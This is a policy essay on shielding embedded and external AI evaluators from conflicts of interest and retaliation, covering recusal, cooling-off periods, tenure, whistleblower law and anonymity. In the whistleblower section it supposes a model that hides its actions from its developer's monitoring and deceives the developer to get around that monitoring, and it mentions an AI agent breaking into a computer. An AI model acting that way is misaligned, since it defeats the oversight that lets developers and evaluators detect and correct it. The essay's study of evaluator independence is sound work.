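Recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest withdraws from the case, fits the research better than any other remedy. The bias that Cornaggia and colleagues found affected only an analyst's future employer, so reassigning that one company would have removed the bias without wasting the analyst's skills.

It is already a crime for US federal employees to work on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating a job. Ethics rules also require them to step aside earlier, such as when they send the company a résumé. These rules apply to CAISI's staff but not to METR's.

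The private bodies' published rules focus on money. Transluce recuses anyone from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependent. It also requires staff to report other potential conflicts, which it may handle with closer supervision instead. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organization under evaluation. Someone in serious talks with a developer about a well-paid job has something very like a financial interest in it, and both bodies could say so in their rules.

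How much it disrupts the work to have evaluators step aside during job talks depends on how many are in talks at once. Suppose each of the six evaluators in METR's team at Anthropic has a 10% chance of being in talks with Anthropic at any time. The chance that at least one of them has to step aside is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. On average the team would lose only a tenth of its capacity, but the loss could be serious if the missing person was its only expert on some part of training. The November assessment had only about two and a half full-time staff, so losing one would have cut staff time by about 40%.

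Recusal can also be partial. On the panels that write American heart treatment guidelines, a member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations affected by that tie. An evaluator discussing a job with a developer could keep running automated tests while colleagues interpreted the results and wrote the report. This would protect the stages where findings are easiest to soften, and the team would still have most of the evaluator's time.

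An evaluator should have to withdraw only after showing interest in a job with the developer. If an approach from the developer were enough, a company could remove its toughest critic by offering that person a job. An evaluator who promptly refuses an offer should be free to continue the evaluation. Evaluators also need to be able to report job talks without their managers treating them as disloyal, or they won't disclose them.

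### Selling shares

Shares create a conflict that is easier to see and remove. An evaluator who owns $2 million of a developer's shares and publishes a finding that lowers the price by 1% loses $20,000. Anthropic's conditions for an evaluator's independence include holding no equity in the company under evaluation.

Rules on shareholdings most affect former employees, who are often the best qualified evaluators. Employees of private companies can usually sell shares only when the company allows it, and after a company goes public, insiders often can't sell for several more months. An evaluation body that insisted they sell immediately would lose some of these people or force them to give up a large sum. It is more reasonable to let them evaluate other developers until they can sell.

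Shares in a rival also matter, since a harsh report on OpenAI could benefit someone who owns part of Anthropic. But there are only a few leading developers, so if shares in one barred an evaluator from assessing its rivals, the evaluator might have no major company left to evaluate. Disclosure and close supervision may therefore have to be enough for small holdings in rivals, though not for large ones. Transluce's policy sensibly distinguishes ordinary index funds from direct holdings, because one report will hardly affect a fund's value.

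Evaluators can't give up friendships as easily as they can sell shares. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, but if it also barred its staff from knowing any of them, it would have almost nobody to hire. It could apply the accountants' standard to the person who leads each assessment and the person who approves it, and only record other close relationships. This would address Gyges's worry about managers, who influence both the report and the evaluator's career.

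### Waiting before a new job

Cooling-off periods make a future job less attractive by delaying it. Congress imposed one on senior bank examiners in 2004, after the government's lead examiner at Riggs Bank took a job there. Senate investigators reported that the examiner had opposed formal action against the bank over its weak controls on money laundering. An examiner who led a bank's supervision for two or more of their last 12 months in government must now wait a year before working for that bank.

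In the model, a waiting period reduces G. For example, an evaluator with a secure post might face only a 5% chance of retaliation, with a loss of 80 if it happens, but hope for a job worth 30. The reasons to soften then total 0.05 × 80 + 30 = 34, against 20 for reporting in full. If a one-year wait leaves only a 50% chance that the job will still be available, G falls to 15 and the total to 19, so the evaluator reports in full, though only just. A waiting period does less for someone whose main fear is losing access.

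A one-year wait may be too long in AI, where models and an evaluator's inside knowledge go out of date quickly. It would also discourage good people from becoming evaluators, since a young researcher choosing between a developer and an evaluation body might not accept being kept out of one of the few leading companies for a year. A six-month wait, limited to developers whose models the person had recently judged, would be easier to accept. The evaluation body could pay the person's salary during the wait, and it could afford to do this for six people leaving over several years.

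A waiting period would be difficult to enforce without legislation. METR is based in Berkeley, and California law voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job, so METR probably couldn't hold its former staff to one. A promise by Anthropic not to hire them might create problems under competition law.

Auditing has a cooling-off rule that penalises the audit firm. If a listed American company hires a member of its audit team into a senior financial role within a year, the firm generally can't continue as its auditor. Copying this rule for AI would be a mistake for now, because a developer could get rid of an evaluation body it didn't want by hiring one of its staff, and only one or two other bodies might have the right skills.

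Waiting periods can also apply to evaluators hired from industry, but they do more harm there. A ban on recent developer employees would have excluded Collin Burns, the former Anthropic employee who briefly headed CAISI, when the government was already struggling to find people who understood the most advanced models. It makes more sense to bar these hires from evaluating their former employer's models for a year and let them evaluate other developers' models.

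### Rotation and checking past work

Regulators often rotate staff to keep them from growing too close to the companies they oversee. The American nuclear regulator, whose resident inspectors are another model for embedded evaluation, has limited an inspector's stay at one plant to seven years. This guards against friendships that build slowly, but it wouldn't have prevented the change that Beim's interviewee described, which took three weeks.

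METR lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders. If it rotated a new team of six into Anthropic every year, it would run out of new people to send after a little over four years, and each team would spend part of its year learning how the company works. Replacing two of the six each year would preserve more knowledge and still bring in people who aren't yet used to the company.

Another option is to have someone who has never worked inside the developer review each draft. Anthropic's terms make this awkward, because the METR team can't share its work with the rest of METR's staff. Anthropic could clear one or two reviewers to read the drafts and the evidence behind them without working in its offices. Segarra's experience suggests that these reviewers would be no use if their superiors overruled them whenever the developer objected.

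Since the financial crisis, American law has also required a credit rating agency to review an analyst's recent ratings of a company when that company hires the analyst, and to correct any that the conflict of interest influenced. An evaluation body could do the same whenever a developer hired one of its evaluators. Two colleagues would compare the evaluator's drafts from the past year with the final reports, look for findings that had become milder without new evidence, and publish what they found. This would raise the chance of exposing a softened report without delaying anyone's career. The evaluation body would have to keep the drafts and test records itself, because the developer may have ended its access to the model by then.

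## Job security and legal protection from retaliation

Limits on job offers and shareholdings reduce what an evaluator can gain from a lenient report, but they don't help an evaluator who fears being fired for a critical one. Job security makes firing harder, and whistleblower law punishes or reverses it afterward. Both reduce L, the loss from retaliation in the model of how an evaluator decides what to report.

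Job security and legal protection would have to greatly reduce the evaluator's loss from retaliation. In the original example, the evaluator reports in full only if that loss falls from 80 to below about 33, so a protection that covers only half of the damage would not be enough.

### Forms of tenure

Under the strongest kind of tenure, an employer can dismiss an evaluator only for cause, such as misconduct or persistently poor work, and the evaluator can appeal to someone outside the organization. Most American career civil servants have had roughly this protection for decades.

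A fixed term that outlasts a government protects an evaluator from a change of administration. American presidents serve four-year terms and British parliaments last at most five years, so a six-year term would be long enough in either country. But a fixed term gives little protection if a superior can end it early. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term, yet President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, on the day her bureau published weak job figures.

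A right to return to another post makes dismissal much less harmful to an evaluator, though it doesn't prevent it. American university researchers can already join a federal agency on loan for up to four years and keep their university jobs. A researcher who fell out with the agency over a finding could return to the university early. This arrangement would suit AI evaluation well, as long as the job the evaluator returns to isn't at a developer.

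### What evaluators have now

New federal employees spend their first year or two on probation, when an agency can dismiss them easily. On the first day of the Trump administration in January 2025, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing them. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* points out that nearly all of the institute's staff were on probation, so following the suggestion would have destroyed it. That did not happen, and the personnel office later clarified that it wasn't directing agencies to fire anyone.

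Nobody aimed this threat at a particular finding, but a new evaluation body consists almost entirely of recent hires, so its staff have the least protection while it is establishing its reputation. The staff who stayed have presumably finished probation by now, but newer hires at CAISI have not. Under an April 2025 executive order, the newer hires' jobs end automatically unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest.

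Finishing probation also gives federal employees less protection than it used to. On June 3, 2026, Trump signed an order moving some career staff in policy-related posts into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, where agencies can dismiss them at will. These staff can no longer appeal suspensions, demotions or firings to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the independent body that hears such cases (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). McKenzie puts the number of people moved at 8,000 and Government Executive (2026) puts it at nearly 10,000, both far below the administration's earlier estimate of 50,000 (Global Government Forum, *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*).

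Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* cites a White House official who told reporters that almost all the affected posts are at or above GS-15, the top ordinary grade of the civil service. CAISSI staff who run tests are probably below that level, though the people who approve the reports may not be. Lawfare expects more such transfers, so evaluators can't count on keeping their job protection.

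In some cases the administration has gone further and dismissed career staff by citing the president's Article II powers, as if civil service law did not apply. The courts have not settled whether it can do this. In June 2026 a full federal appeals court took the rare step of agreeing to hear a case about such firings (Wagner, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*, 2026). In October, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that such firings violate both civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026). In December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge proceed (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*, 2026). A CAISSI evaluator dismissed this way today might well win, but only after a long case.

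Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute are in a better position. They work for a government department, and British employees who have been in a job for two years can challenge an unfair dismissal before a tribunal. The two-year requirement falls to six months in January 2027. Letting a fixed-term contract run out also counts as a dismissal under British law, so the institute couldn't avoid the rule by hiring people for short periods. But tribunals usually award money and rarely give people their jobs back.

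METR's staff in California have the least formal security. Employment there is at will by default, so an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. A nonprofit that relies on donations can't credibly promise anyone a job for life, but it could promise severance pay. For example, METR could owe a year's salary to anyone it dismissed within 12 months of an adverse finding, unless an outside panel agreed there was good cause. If the six evaluators at Anthropic each earned $200,000 (an invented figure), this would cost at most $1.2 million.

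### Evidence from judges

Nobody appears to have measured whether evaluators with secure jobs write more candid reports. The closest case that has been measured is American state judges. Some serve until retirement, while others must periodically win over voters or politicians to keep their jobs.

Huber and Gordon studied 22,095 criminal sentences from Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Trial judges there face voters every ten years, and their sentences became harsher as the election approached. Huber and Gordon attributed 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison time to this effect. In Washington State, Berdejó and Yuchtman found that sentences for serious crimes were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning. Both studies found changes over time, so differences in character between elected and appointed judges can't easily explain them.

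Joanna Shepherd's work on state supreme courts is more relevant to a government institute, because some of the judges needed a governor or legislature to reappoint them. These judges were more likely to side with those branches of government when the branches were parties to a case. Shepherd also found that judges with permanent tenure, or in their last term before mandatory retirement, didn't adjust their votes to please whoever controlled reappointment.

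A CAISI evaluator whose job depends on the administration is in much the same position as a judge whose job depends on the governor. The comparison fits METR's evaluators less well, since Anthropic controls their access but not their employment. Criminal sentences are also public and easy to compare, unlike softened wording in a technical report. And the studies show that judges without job security respond to the people who control their jobs, which doesn't quite show that they judge badly, since some voters would say the harsher sentences were right.

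In these studies, the pressure seems to grow as renewal approaches, which matters for the design of fixed terms. If evaluators softened their reports only in the last year before a renewal, this would affect half of their work under two-year contracts and a sixth under six-year contracts. A single term with no renewal would remove this pressure, but it would also leave the evaluator looking for work at the end, quite possibly at a developer. It would therefore work best with a right to return to an earlier post.

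### Disclosing a suppressed finding

Suppose an evaluator's tests show that a new model can hide its actions from its developer's monitoring system. A manager deletes the finding from the report, and the evaluator sends the original to the authorities. Whether the law protects the evaluator from retaliation depends mostly on who pays them:

| Law | Civil servant | Self-employed contractor | Embedded third-party evaluator |
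|---|---|---|---|
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, but not in Schedule Policy/Career posts | No, though a separate law covers many people working on federal contracts | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Probably not |
| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably not | Yes, against whoever pays them | Only against their own employer |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes | Yes, where an EU country's law applies |
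| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Yes, except in the intelligence services | Only if the law counts them as a worker | Against their own employer, and perhaps against the developer |

A CAISI evaluator has the best claim to protection under current American law. The law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and since 2012 it has also covered some reports of censored research and technical information. The Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, investigates complaints of retaliation. The evaluator would still be wise to go to an inspector general or Congress rather than a newspaper, because it is a crime for federal officials to release a company's trade secrets without authority.

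An evaluator in a Schedule Policy/Career post loses much of this protection. Defense One (2026) reports that complaints from these employees go to their own agency's general counsel. The office that would normally defend the agency would then decide whether the agency had done anything wrong.

The law for federal contractors has a different gap when a federal official is behind the reprisal. A contractor that dismisses a tester to please someone at the Commerce Department may be liable while the official is not. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect contractors when a federal employee orders the reprisal, according to the Senate record on congress.wiki (2026).

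SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, mostly protects people who work inside AI developers. The text on FindLaw forbids a developer to punish a "covered employee" for certain disclosures or to use a contract to prevent those disclosures. The San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts also covered contractors and board members, but the final amendment limited protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, concludes that evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation.

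An embedded evaluator's one remaining argument is that they are a covered employee. The definition on FindLaw doesn't specify whose employee the person must be, and a METR evaluator embedded at Anthropic could point out that their job is to assess the risks it describes. This argument is unlikely to succeed, because the rest of the section concerns a developer's duties to its own workforce.

Even an evaluator covered by SB 53 would have trouble getting its protection for reporting this finding. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but not if it occurred in a test designed to elicit it. The developer would therefore not have broken its duty to report incidents. The evaluator would have to show reasonable cause to believe, for example, that the developer had misled the public or that the model posed a catastrophic risk, which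 means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

SB 53's rule on proof is better. Once an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. But the state can fine a developer only $10,000 for retaliation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is like a $2 fine for someone who earns $100,000. LawAI notes that employees can also sue for damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts further litigation over what courts can award.

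California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a violation of law to the government. If a METR evaluator reported that Anthropic had broken SB 53, the law would probably protect them from retaliation by METR but not by Anthropic.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues, would fix some of this. It covers employees and independent contractors, and it protects reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even when nobody has broken a law. A whistleblower who wins gets their job back, twice the lost pay, and legal costs. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call the bill the strongest of the current proposals. They report that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text in June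 as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

The bill leaves a gap for third-party evaluators because it defines an employer as whoever pays the person for the work. METR pays its own staff, so the bill would stop METR from punishing an evaluator but would not stop Anthropic from cutting off that evaluator's access. Congress could close the gap by treating a developer as an employer of anyone who evaluates its models and listing loss of access as a form of retaliation.

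The EU's whistleblower directive already protects civil servants, the self-employed, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects organizations that a whistleblower works for, and it counts the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation. So an evaluation body could have its own claim if a developer ended its contract early because one of its staff had gone to the authorities. Since August 2026 the directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. But the evaluator has to report a breach, and a dangerous test result may not be one. An evaluator in San Francisco would also find the directive hard to use, because it works through the laws of EU countries.

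British law protects a wider range of reports, since a danger to any individual's health or safety is enough, but it is stricter about who qualifies. It covers employees and agency workers supplied to another organization, but not people who are genuinely self-employed. An embedded evaluator could argue that the evaluation body had supplied them to the developer, though a tribunal might decide that they were evaluating the developer rather than working for it.

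Under all these laws, the evaluator still has to show that the developer's action was retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. A developer that declines to renew an evaluator's access can give an innocent reason even more easily, because it never had to grant the access. Winning can also take years, as it did for the EPA scientists.

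### Safe harbors and indemnity

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to officials. If an evaluator publishes a finding without permission, the developer may sue for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets.

Federal law already gives limited immunity to anyone who passes a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The secret's owner can't sue them under trade secret law for doing so. The immunity covers contractors and third-party evaluators as well as employees, but not publishing the secret or reporting a danger that breaks no law.

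A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as reporting a flaw privately first. Software companies have made such promises to security researchers for years, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. The leading companies' terms of service also forbade much of the testing that safety research requires. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor.

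These proposals are mainly for researchers who test public models without an invitation. METR and Transluce have permission to test, so they need a safe harbor that covers publication. A contract could bar the developer from suing over anything that has gone through the agreed redaction process, and require it to bring any other claim against the evaluation body, never an individual. A developer would lose little by agreeing, since it could still sue the evaluation body over a real leak.

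Former employees of developers may need an extra clause. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Someone who had signed such a promise would be a poor choice to evaluate OpenAI's models, and an evaluation body should ask candidates about such promises before hiring them.

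Indemnity means someone else pays if a developer sues anyway. In the United States, the government generally takes the place of its employees when someone sues them for harm caused in the course of their work. California law requires private employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs, which would include the cost of defending a lawsuit over an approved report. It would probably not cover a lawsuit over a report that the evaluator leaked against instructions.

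METR's promise to cover a lawsuit is also limited by its funds, and a large developer could outspend it on lawyers. A shared legal fund would help, particularly if it also covered evaluators whose own employer had suppressed the finding. An independent lawyer could decide which of these cases deserved support, so that the evaluators who most need indemnity would not have to request it from the managers they were accusing.

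### Objections to tenure

Critics of tenure usually object that it protects people who do bad work. The White House's June order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, cites surveys in which only a quarter of supervisors believed they could remove a seriously underperforming employee. This problem is real, and it would be worse in a small evaluation body. At METR, one weak evaluator would be 4% of the technical staff and might be the only person working on a particular risk.

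For-cause protection still allows dismissal for poor work, so its strength depends on who judges the work and by what measure. If colleagues rerun an evaluator's tests and repeatedly get different results, that is good evidence of incompetence. Missed deadlines and complaints from developers are much weaker evidence, because a developer can cause both. An employer should be able to rely freely on failed reruns, but should need outside agreement before relying on missed deadlines or developer complaints.

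A related objection is that AI changes too fast for evaluators to have secure jobs. Someone hired in 2023 to write multiple-choice tests may not be much use in 2026, when evaluators have to study thousands of cooperating agents. This is a strong argument against tenure for life and a reasonable one against even a six-year term. A better compromise might be a three-year term with dismissal only for cause, followed by a year's guaranteed pay. The term would outlast most disputes about a particular model, though not a government. The guaranteed pay would give the evaluator time to find a job somewhere other than at a developer.

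The most serious objection is that an employer can punish people without dismissing them. Japan's judges have very secure jobs, but the courts' central administration moves them to a new post every few years. Ramseyer and Rasmusen found that judges who had ruled against the government in politically sensitive cases tended to get less attractive posts afterward. EPA managers similarly transferred a scientist out of work on new chemicals.

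Suppose tenure cuts the chance of dismissal in the original example from 0.3 to 0.05, but managers respond by moving the evaluator to dull work, and the chance of this is 0.3, the same as the original chance of dismissal. If the evaluator counts the move as a loss of 40, the reasons to soften the report total 0.05 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 10 = 26, still more than the 20 for reporting in full. Tenure changes the outcome only if the evaluator counts the move as a loss of less than 20.

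Any protection for an evaluator's job should also cover their assignment to a particular assessment. An evaluation body could agree not to take anyone off an assessment between the first draft and publication without giving written reasons to someone outside the team. It could also refuse developers' requests to replace a named evaluator, except for listed reasons such as a security breach. OpenAI's right to approve individual Transluce staff makes this harder, since a refusal on security grounds may be impossible to check. Transluce's promise to publish what OpenAI refuses would help if it also covered refusals to approve staff, even without naming them.

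## Anonymity and joint authorship

Job security protects an evaluator after a developer or manager has worked out whom to blame for a finding. Anonymity tries to stop them from working it out. An evaluator can be anonymous to one group of people and well known to another, so it matters who can't see the name:

| Arrangement | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name hidden from the public | Harassment, hostile press coverage and searches through the evaluator's past | Retaliation by the developer or employer, who both know the name |
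| Name hidden from the developer | Lawsuits, lost job offers and complaints aimed at that person | Punishment of the whole team, and pressure from the employer |
| Name hidden from superiors | Poor ratings, transfers and dismissal | Discovery, since superiors usually assign the work |
| Report signed only by the institution | Readers linking a finding to a person | Retaliation by anyone who knows who was on the team |

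METR has published in several of these ways. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026), an August post about attacks on METR's computer systems, lists only the organization as author. A month later, METR's president published written testimony to a Senate subcommittee under their own name (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report named three authors.

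Hiding a name from superiors works better for complaints than for reports. At the EPA, for example, the manager who assigned a chemical to a scientist knew who had assessed it. Even for complaints, the protection depends on the people handling them. An official forwarded the EPA scientists' names to everyone they had accused.

### When the developer knows the team

Most embedded evaluators can't stay anonymous to the developer. Anthropic gave six METR staff desks and computers, so it knows who they all are. A random guess at who wrote an unsigned passage would be right one time in six, and the company can do much better than that. If one evaluator spent three weeks asking employees about a training method, and the report then criticizes that method, the employees will know who the criticism came from.

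External evaluators are harder to identify, but specialists' methods often reveal who they are. Perhaps only a handful of people can run a particular test of biological knowledge or analyze a model's internal workings in a particular way, and the developer's researchers have read their papers.

Joint authorship is more realistic for a small team. If all six evaluators sign the whole report, the developer knows who was involved but not who insisted on the harshest paragraph. American appeals courts do something similar when they issue an opinion in the name of the court, without saying which judge wrote it. This works only if the team keeps its internal arguments private, and each member may wrongly assume that someone else has checked the weak parts.

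### Less retaliation, less responsibility

In the model of the evaluator's choice, anonymity lowers p, the chance of retaliation. It also lowers q, if q now means the chance that someone exposes a softened report and traces it to its author. The figures below are invented, apart from the first row, which is the original example:

| Arrangement | p | q | Reasons to report in full | Reasons to soften | Result |
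|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author named | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | 34 | Softened |
| Nobody can trace the author | 0.1 | 0.02 | 12 | 18 | Softened |
| Developer and public can't trace the author, but an investigator can | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 18 | Full report |

When p is 0.1, the evaluator reports in full only if q stays above 0.08. Complete anonymity would therefore protect brave and lazy evaluators equally. How much this matters depends on whether people do better work when their names are on it, which researchers have studied in auditing and scientific peer review.

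### Auditors who sign their names

Since 2009 the partner who leads the audit of a British company has had to sign the report personally. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared audits before and after the change. In the first year, companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold. Meeting one can be a sign that managers have adjusted profits to reach it. Abnormal accruals, which are unusually large accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better, also fell. Auditors issued significantly more qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts, and charged higher fees.

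The increase in qualified reports matters most here because a qualified report is an auditor's version of an adverse finding. The signature requirement took effect just after the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. Carcello and Li addressed this by comparing the British companies with similar ones in the United States and the rest of Europe, and they still generally found signs of better audits.

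American results are much less encouraging. Since January 31, 2017, audit firms have had to name the lead partner, but not in the audit report, where the partner still signs only the firm's name. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* explains that the name goes on a separate public form, which firms must file with the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, within 35 days after the report becomes public. The big firms had opposed naming partners in the report, partly because they feared lawsuits and partly because readers might mistake a team's work for one person's.

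*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audit quality and fees both rose significantly in the first year of the American rule. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) found much the same rise, but also looked at companies that the rule had not newly affected, some of which had already been naming their audit partner at shareholder meetings. On eight of nine measures of quality, the companies with newly named partners did not improve significantly more than the others, and the data made an effect larger than a third of a standard deviation unlikely. The ninth measure was how quickly companies recognized bad news in their accounts, and on this the companies with newly named partners did improve significantly more.

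Chan Li worked on both the British study and this one, so the different results don't come from rival groups of researchers. Signing a report may affect people in a way that being named on a form does not. American auditors also already faced more lawsuits and closer inspection than British ones, so naming them could add less. Investors may not have been paying attention, since CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) describes early studies that found no significant market reaction to the forms. Printing an AI evaluator's name in an appendix that nobody reads would probably have as little effect.

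### Signed peer reviews

A company always knows who leads its audit, so only outsiders learned something new when British auditors signed their reports by name. Signed peer review is closer to what an AI evaluator fears, because the scientist under review learns who wrote the criticism.

*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a randomized trial at the medical journal *BMJ*. Each of 125 papers went to two reviewers, and the researchers asked one of them, chosen at random, for permission to reveal their name to the paper's author. Editors who didn't know which reviewer was to be named then scored the reviews from 1 to 5. Named reviewers averaged 3.09 and anonymous ones 3.06, a trivial difference. Their recommendations didn't differ significantly either. But 35% of the people asked to be named declined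 to review, compared with 23% of the others.

A second *BMJ* trial tested the effect of possible online publication (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web*). All 471 reviewers signed reviews that the author would see, and the journal told about half of them that it might also publish their reviews online. This made no difference to the quality of the reviews, though those reviewers spent 25 minutes longer on them. Of the 1,039 people the journal approached, 55% declined. They declined before knowing which group they would be in, and the most common reason was lack of time, so the prospect of publicity explains at most some of the refusals.

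Walsh and colleagues got a more favorable result at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. Signed reviews scored 3.35 and unsigned ones 3.14, and the signed ones were more courteous. They were also more lenient, with 18% recommending rejection, compared with 33% of unsigned reviews. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a survey of the research, describes the effect of naming reviewers on quality as neutral to positive.

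Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) pooled the randomized trials in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. When reviewers knew they would be named, the quality of their reviews rose slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their odds of recommending rejection were multiplied by 0.56. If anonymous reviewers would reject 40 papers out of 100, named reviewers would reject about 27. The size of this effect on rejections varied a good deal between trials, and some of the anonymous rejections may have been unfair. The pattern is still worrying for AI evaluation, because most of these reviewers had far less to fear from an annoyed author than an evaluator has from an annoyed developer.

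British auditors became tougher when the public learned their names, but peer reviewers became more lenient when the people they judged learned who they were. It may well be right to hide evaluators from developers while keeping them accountable to readers, though the evidence for this is thin. Bruce and colleagues found no clear difference between trials that revealed reviewers' names to authors and trials that revealed them only to fellow reviewers, who had no grievance against them.

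### The attacks of autumn 2026

The audit and peer-review studies didn't measure what can happen to a named evaluator in a political fight. METR's staff experienced this in September 2026, after Dario Amodei suggested METR as a possible embedded evaluator. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that senior figures in the Trump administration had begun attacking effective altruism. The same day, the New York Post called METR's people "woke elitists" (Barrabi, 2026, *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's handpicked super-woke globalists*).

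The following week, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticized METR's chief executive for having advocated open borders. It also criticized an AI safety researcher who had once called for special censorship measures against Trump. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) cites critics who see the campaign as a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

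An evaluator's opinion of immigration has no bearing on whether an AI agent broke into a computer, but some of what came out that month was relevant. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. That is a reasonable answer, but readers were entitled to ask. Bak-Coleman likewise used public staff pages to show that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, had been a founding adviser at Transluce. Keeping evaluators' names secret would have prevented these fair questions as well as the unfair attacks.

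There is no public evidence that a developer encouraged the attacks, that the attacks changed a finding, or that anyone lost a job because of them. Many of the critics thought METR was too friendly to AI companies. Painter testified to the Senate two weeks after the Post's article, so the publicity didn't silence METR's leaders. It may have had more effect on people who were thinking of becoming evaluators and had once written something embarrassing online.

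### A custodian for names

It should be possible to keep most of the benefits of naming while exposing evaluators to less of this. An independent custodian could hold the names, while the public saw only the institution's. It might work like this:

1. Before an assessment starts, the evaluation body tells the custodian who will run the tests, write the findings and approve the report.
2. Each of these people declares their past jobs, job talks, shareholdings and close relationships with the developer's staff. The custodian checks the declarations and can require someone to step aside.
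3. The report appears under the institution's name, with a statement from the custodian about how many people worked on it and what conflicts they had.
4. The custodian reveals a name only for listed reasons, such as a formal investigation into whether someone softened a finding without new evidence. Neither the developer nor the evaluator's manager can demand it.

This is the last row of the table above, where an investigator can trace the author but the developer can't. Nobody appears to have tried it in AI evaluation. The American audit form separates the name from the report but still makes the name public. Traditional peer review is a closer precedent, because the editor knows the reviewers and can ask about conflicts, while the paper's author sees only the comments. Of the 208 first-choice reviewers who declined in the second *BMJ* trial, 16 cited a conflict of interest.

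Anonymity can also be abused. In traditional peer review, van Rooyen and colleagues mention anonymous reviewers who delayed work they disagreed with or stole ideas from it. A custodian would need to accept and investigate complaints, including those from developers. A developer that suspected an evaluator of passing its secrets to a rival would have a legitimate reason to ask for an investigation, but not to learn the names of the whole team.

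The custodian could be a university or a law firm with no AI clients. The AI Evaluator Forum would be a poor choice because its members are the evaluation bodies themselves. A government agency could come under political pressure to hand over the list. Even a private custodian could not promise complete secrecy, since a court or a congressional committee might order it to produce the names. The custodian would also have to guard against theft, because a list of anonymous evaluators would be an attractive target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others tried to reach its internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

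The main objection is that outsiders would have to trust the custodian's judgment about conflicts. Bak-Coleman could no longer check that judgment against staff pages, and the people who attacked METR in September would probably have called a secret list of evaluators even more sinister. Detailed disclosures would help, but in such a small field they can identify someone. Many AI researchers would recognize "an evaluator whose spouse sits on the developer's board."

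Senior people should therefore still be named publicly. The head of the evaluation body and the person who approves the report could sign it, answer questions about it and take the criticism, while the custodian protects the junior staff who ran the tests. This would keep some of the personal responsibility that seems to have helped in Britain. The custodian would protect evaluators on embedded teams only from the public, so these evaluators would still need guaranteed access and secure jobs to protect them from the developer.

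### Credit and careers

Anonymity hurts an evaluator's career prospects. A researcher who spends eleven weeks on an important assessment and can't put it on a résumé has little to show a university or another evaluation body. But the developer has watched an embedded evaluator work and knows how good they are. Anonymity could therefore make the developer the evaluator's best reference, which would raise G, the gain from keeping the developer happy.

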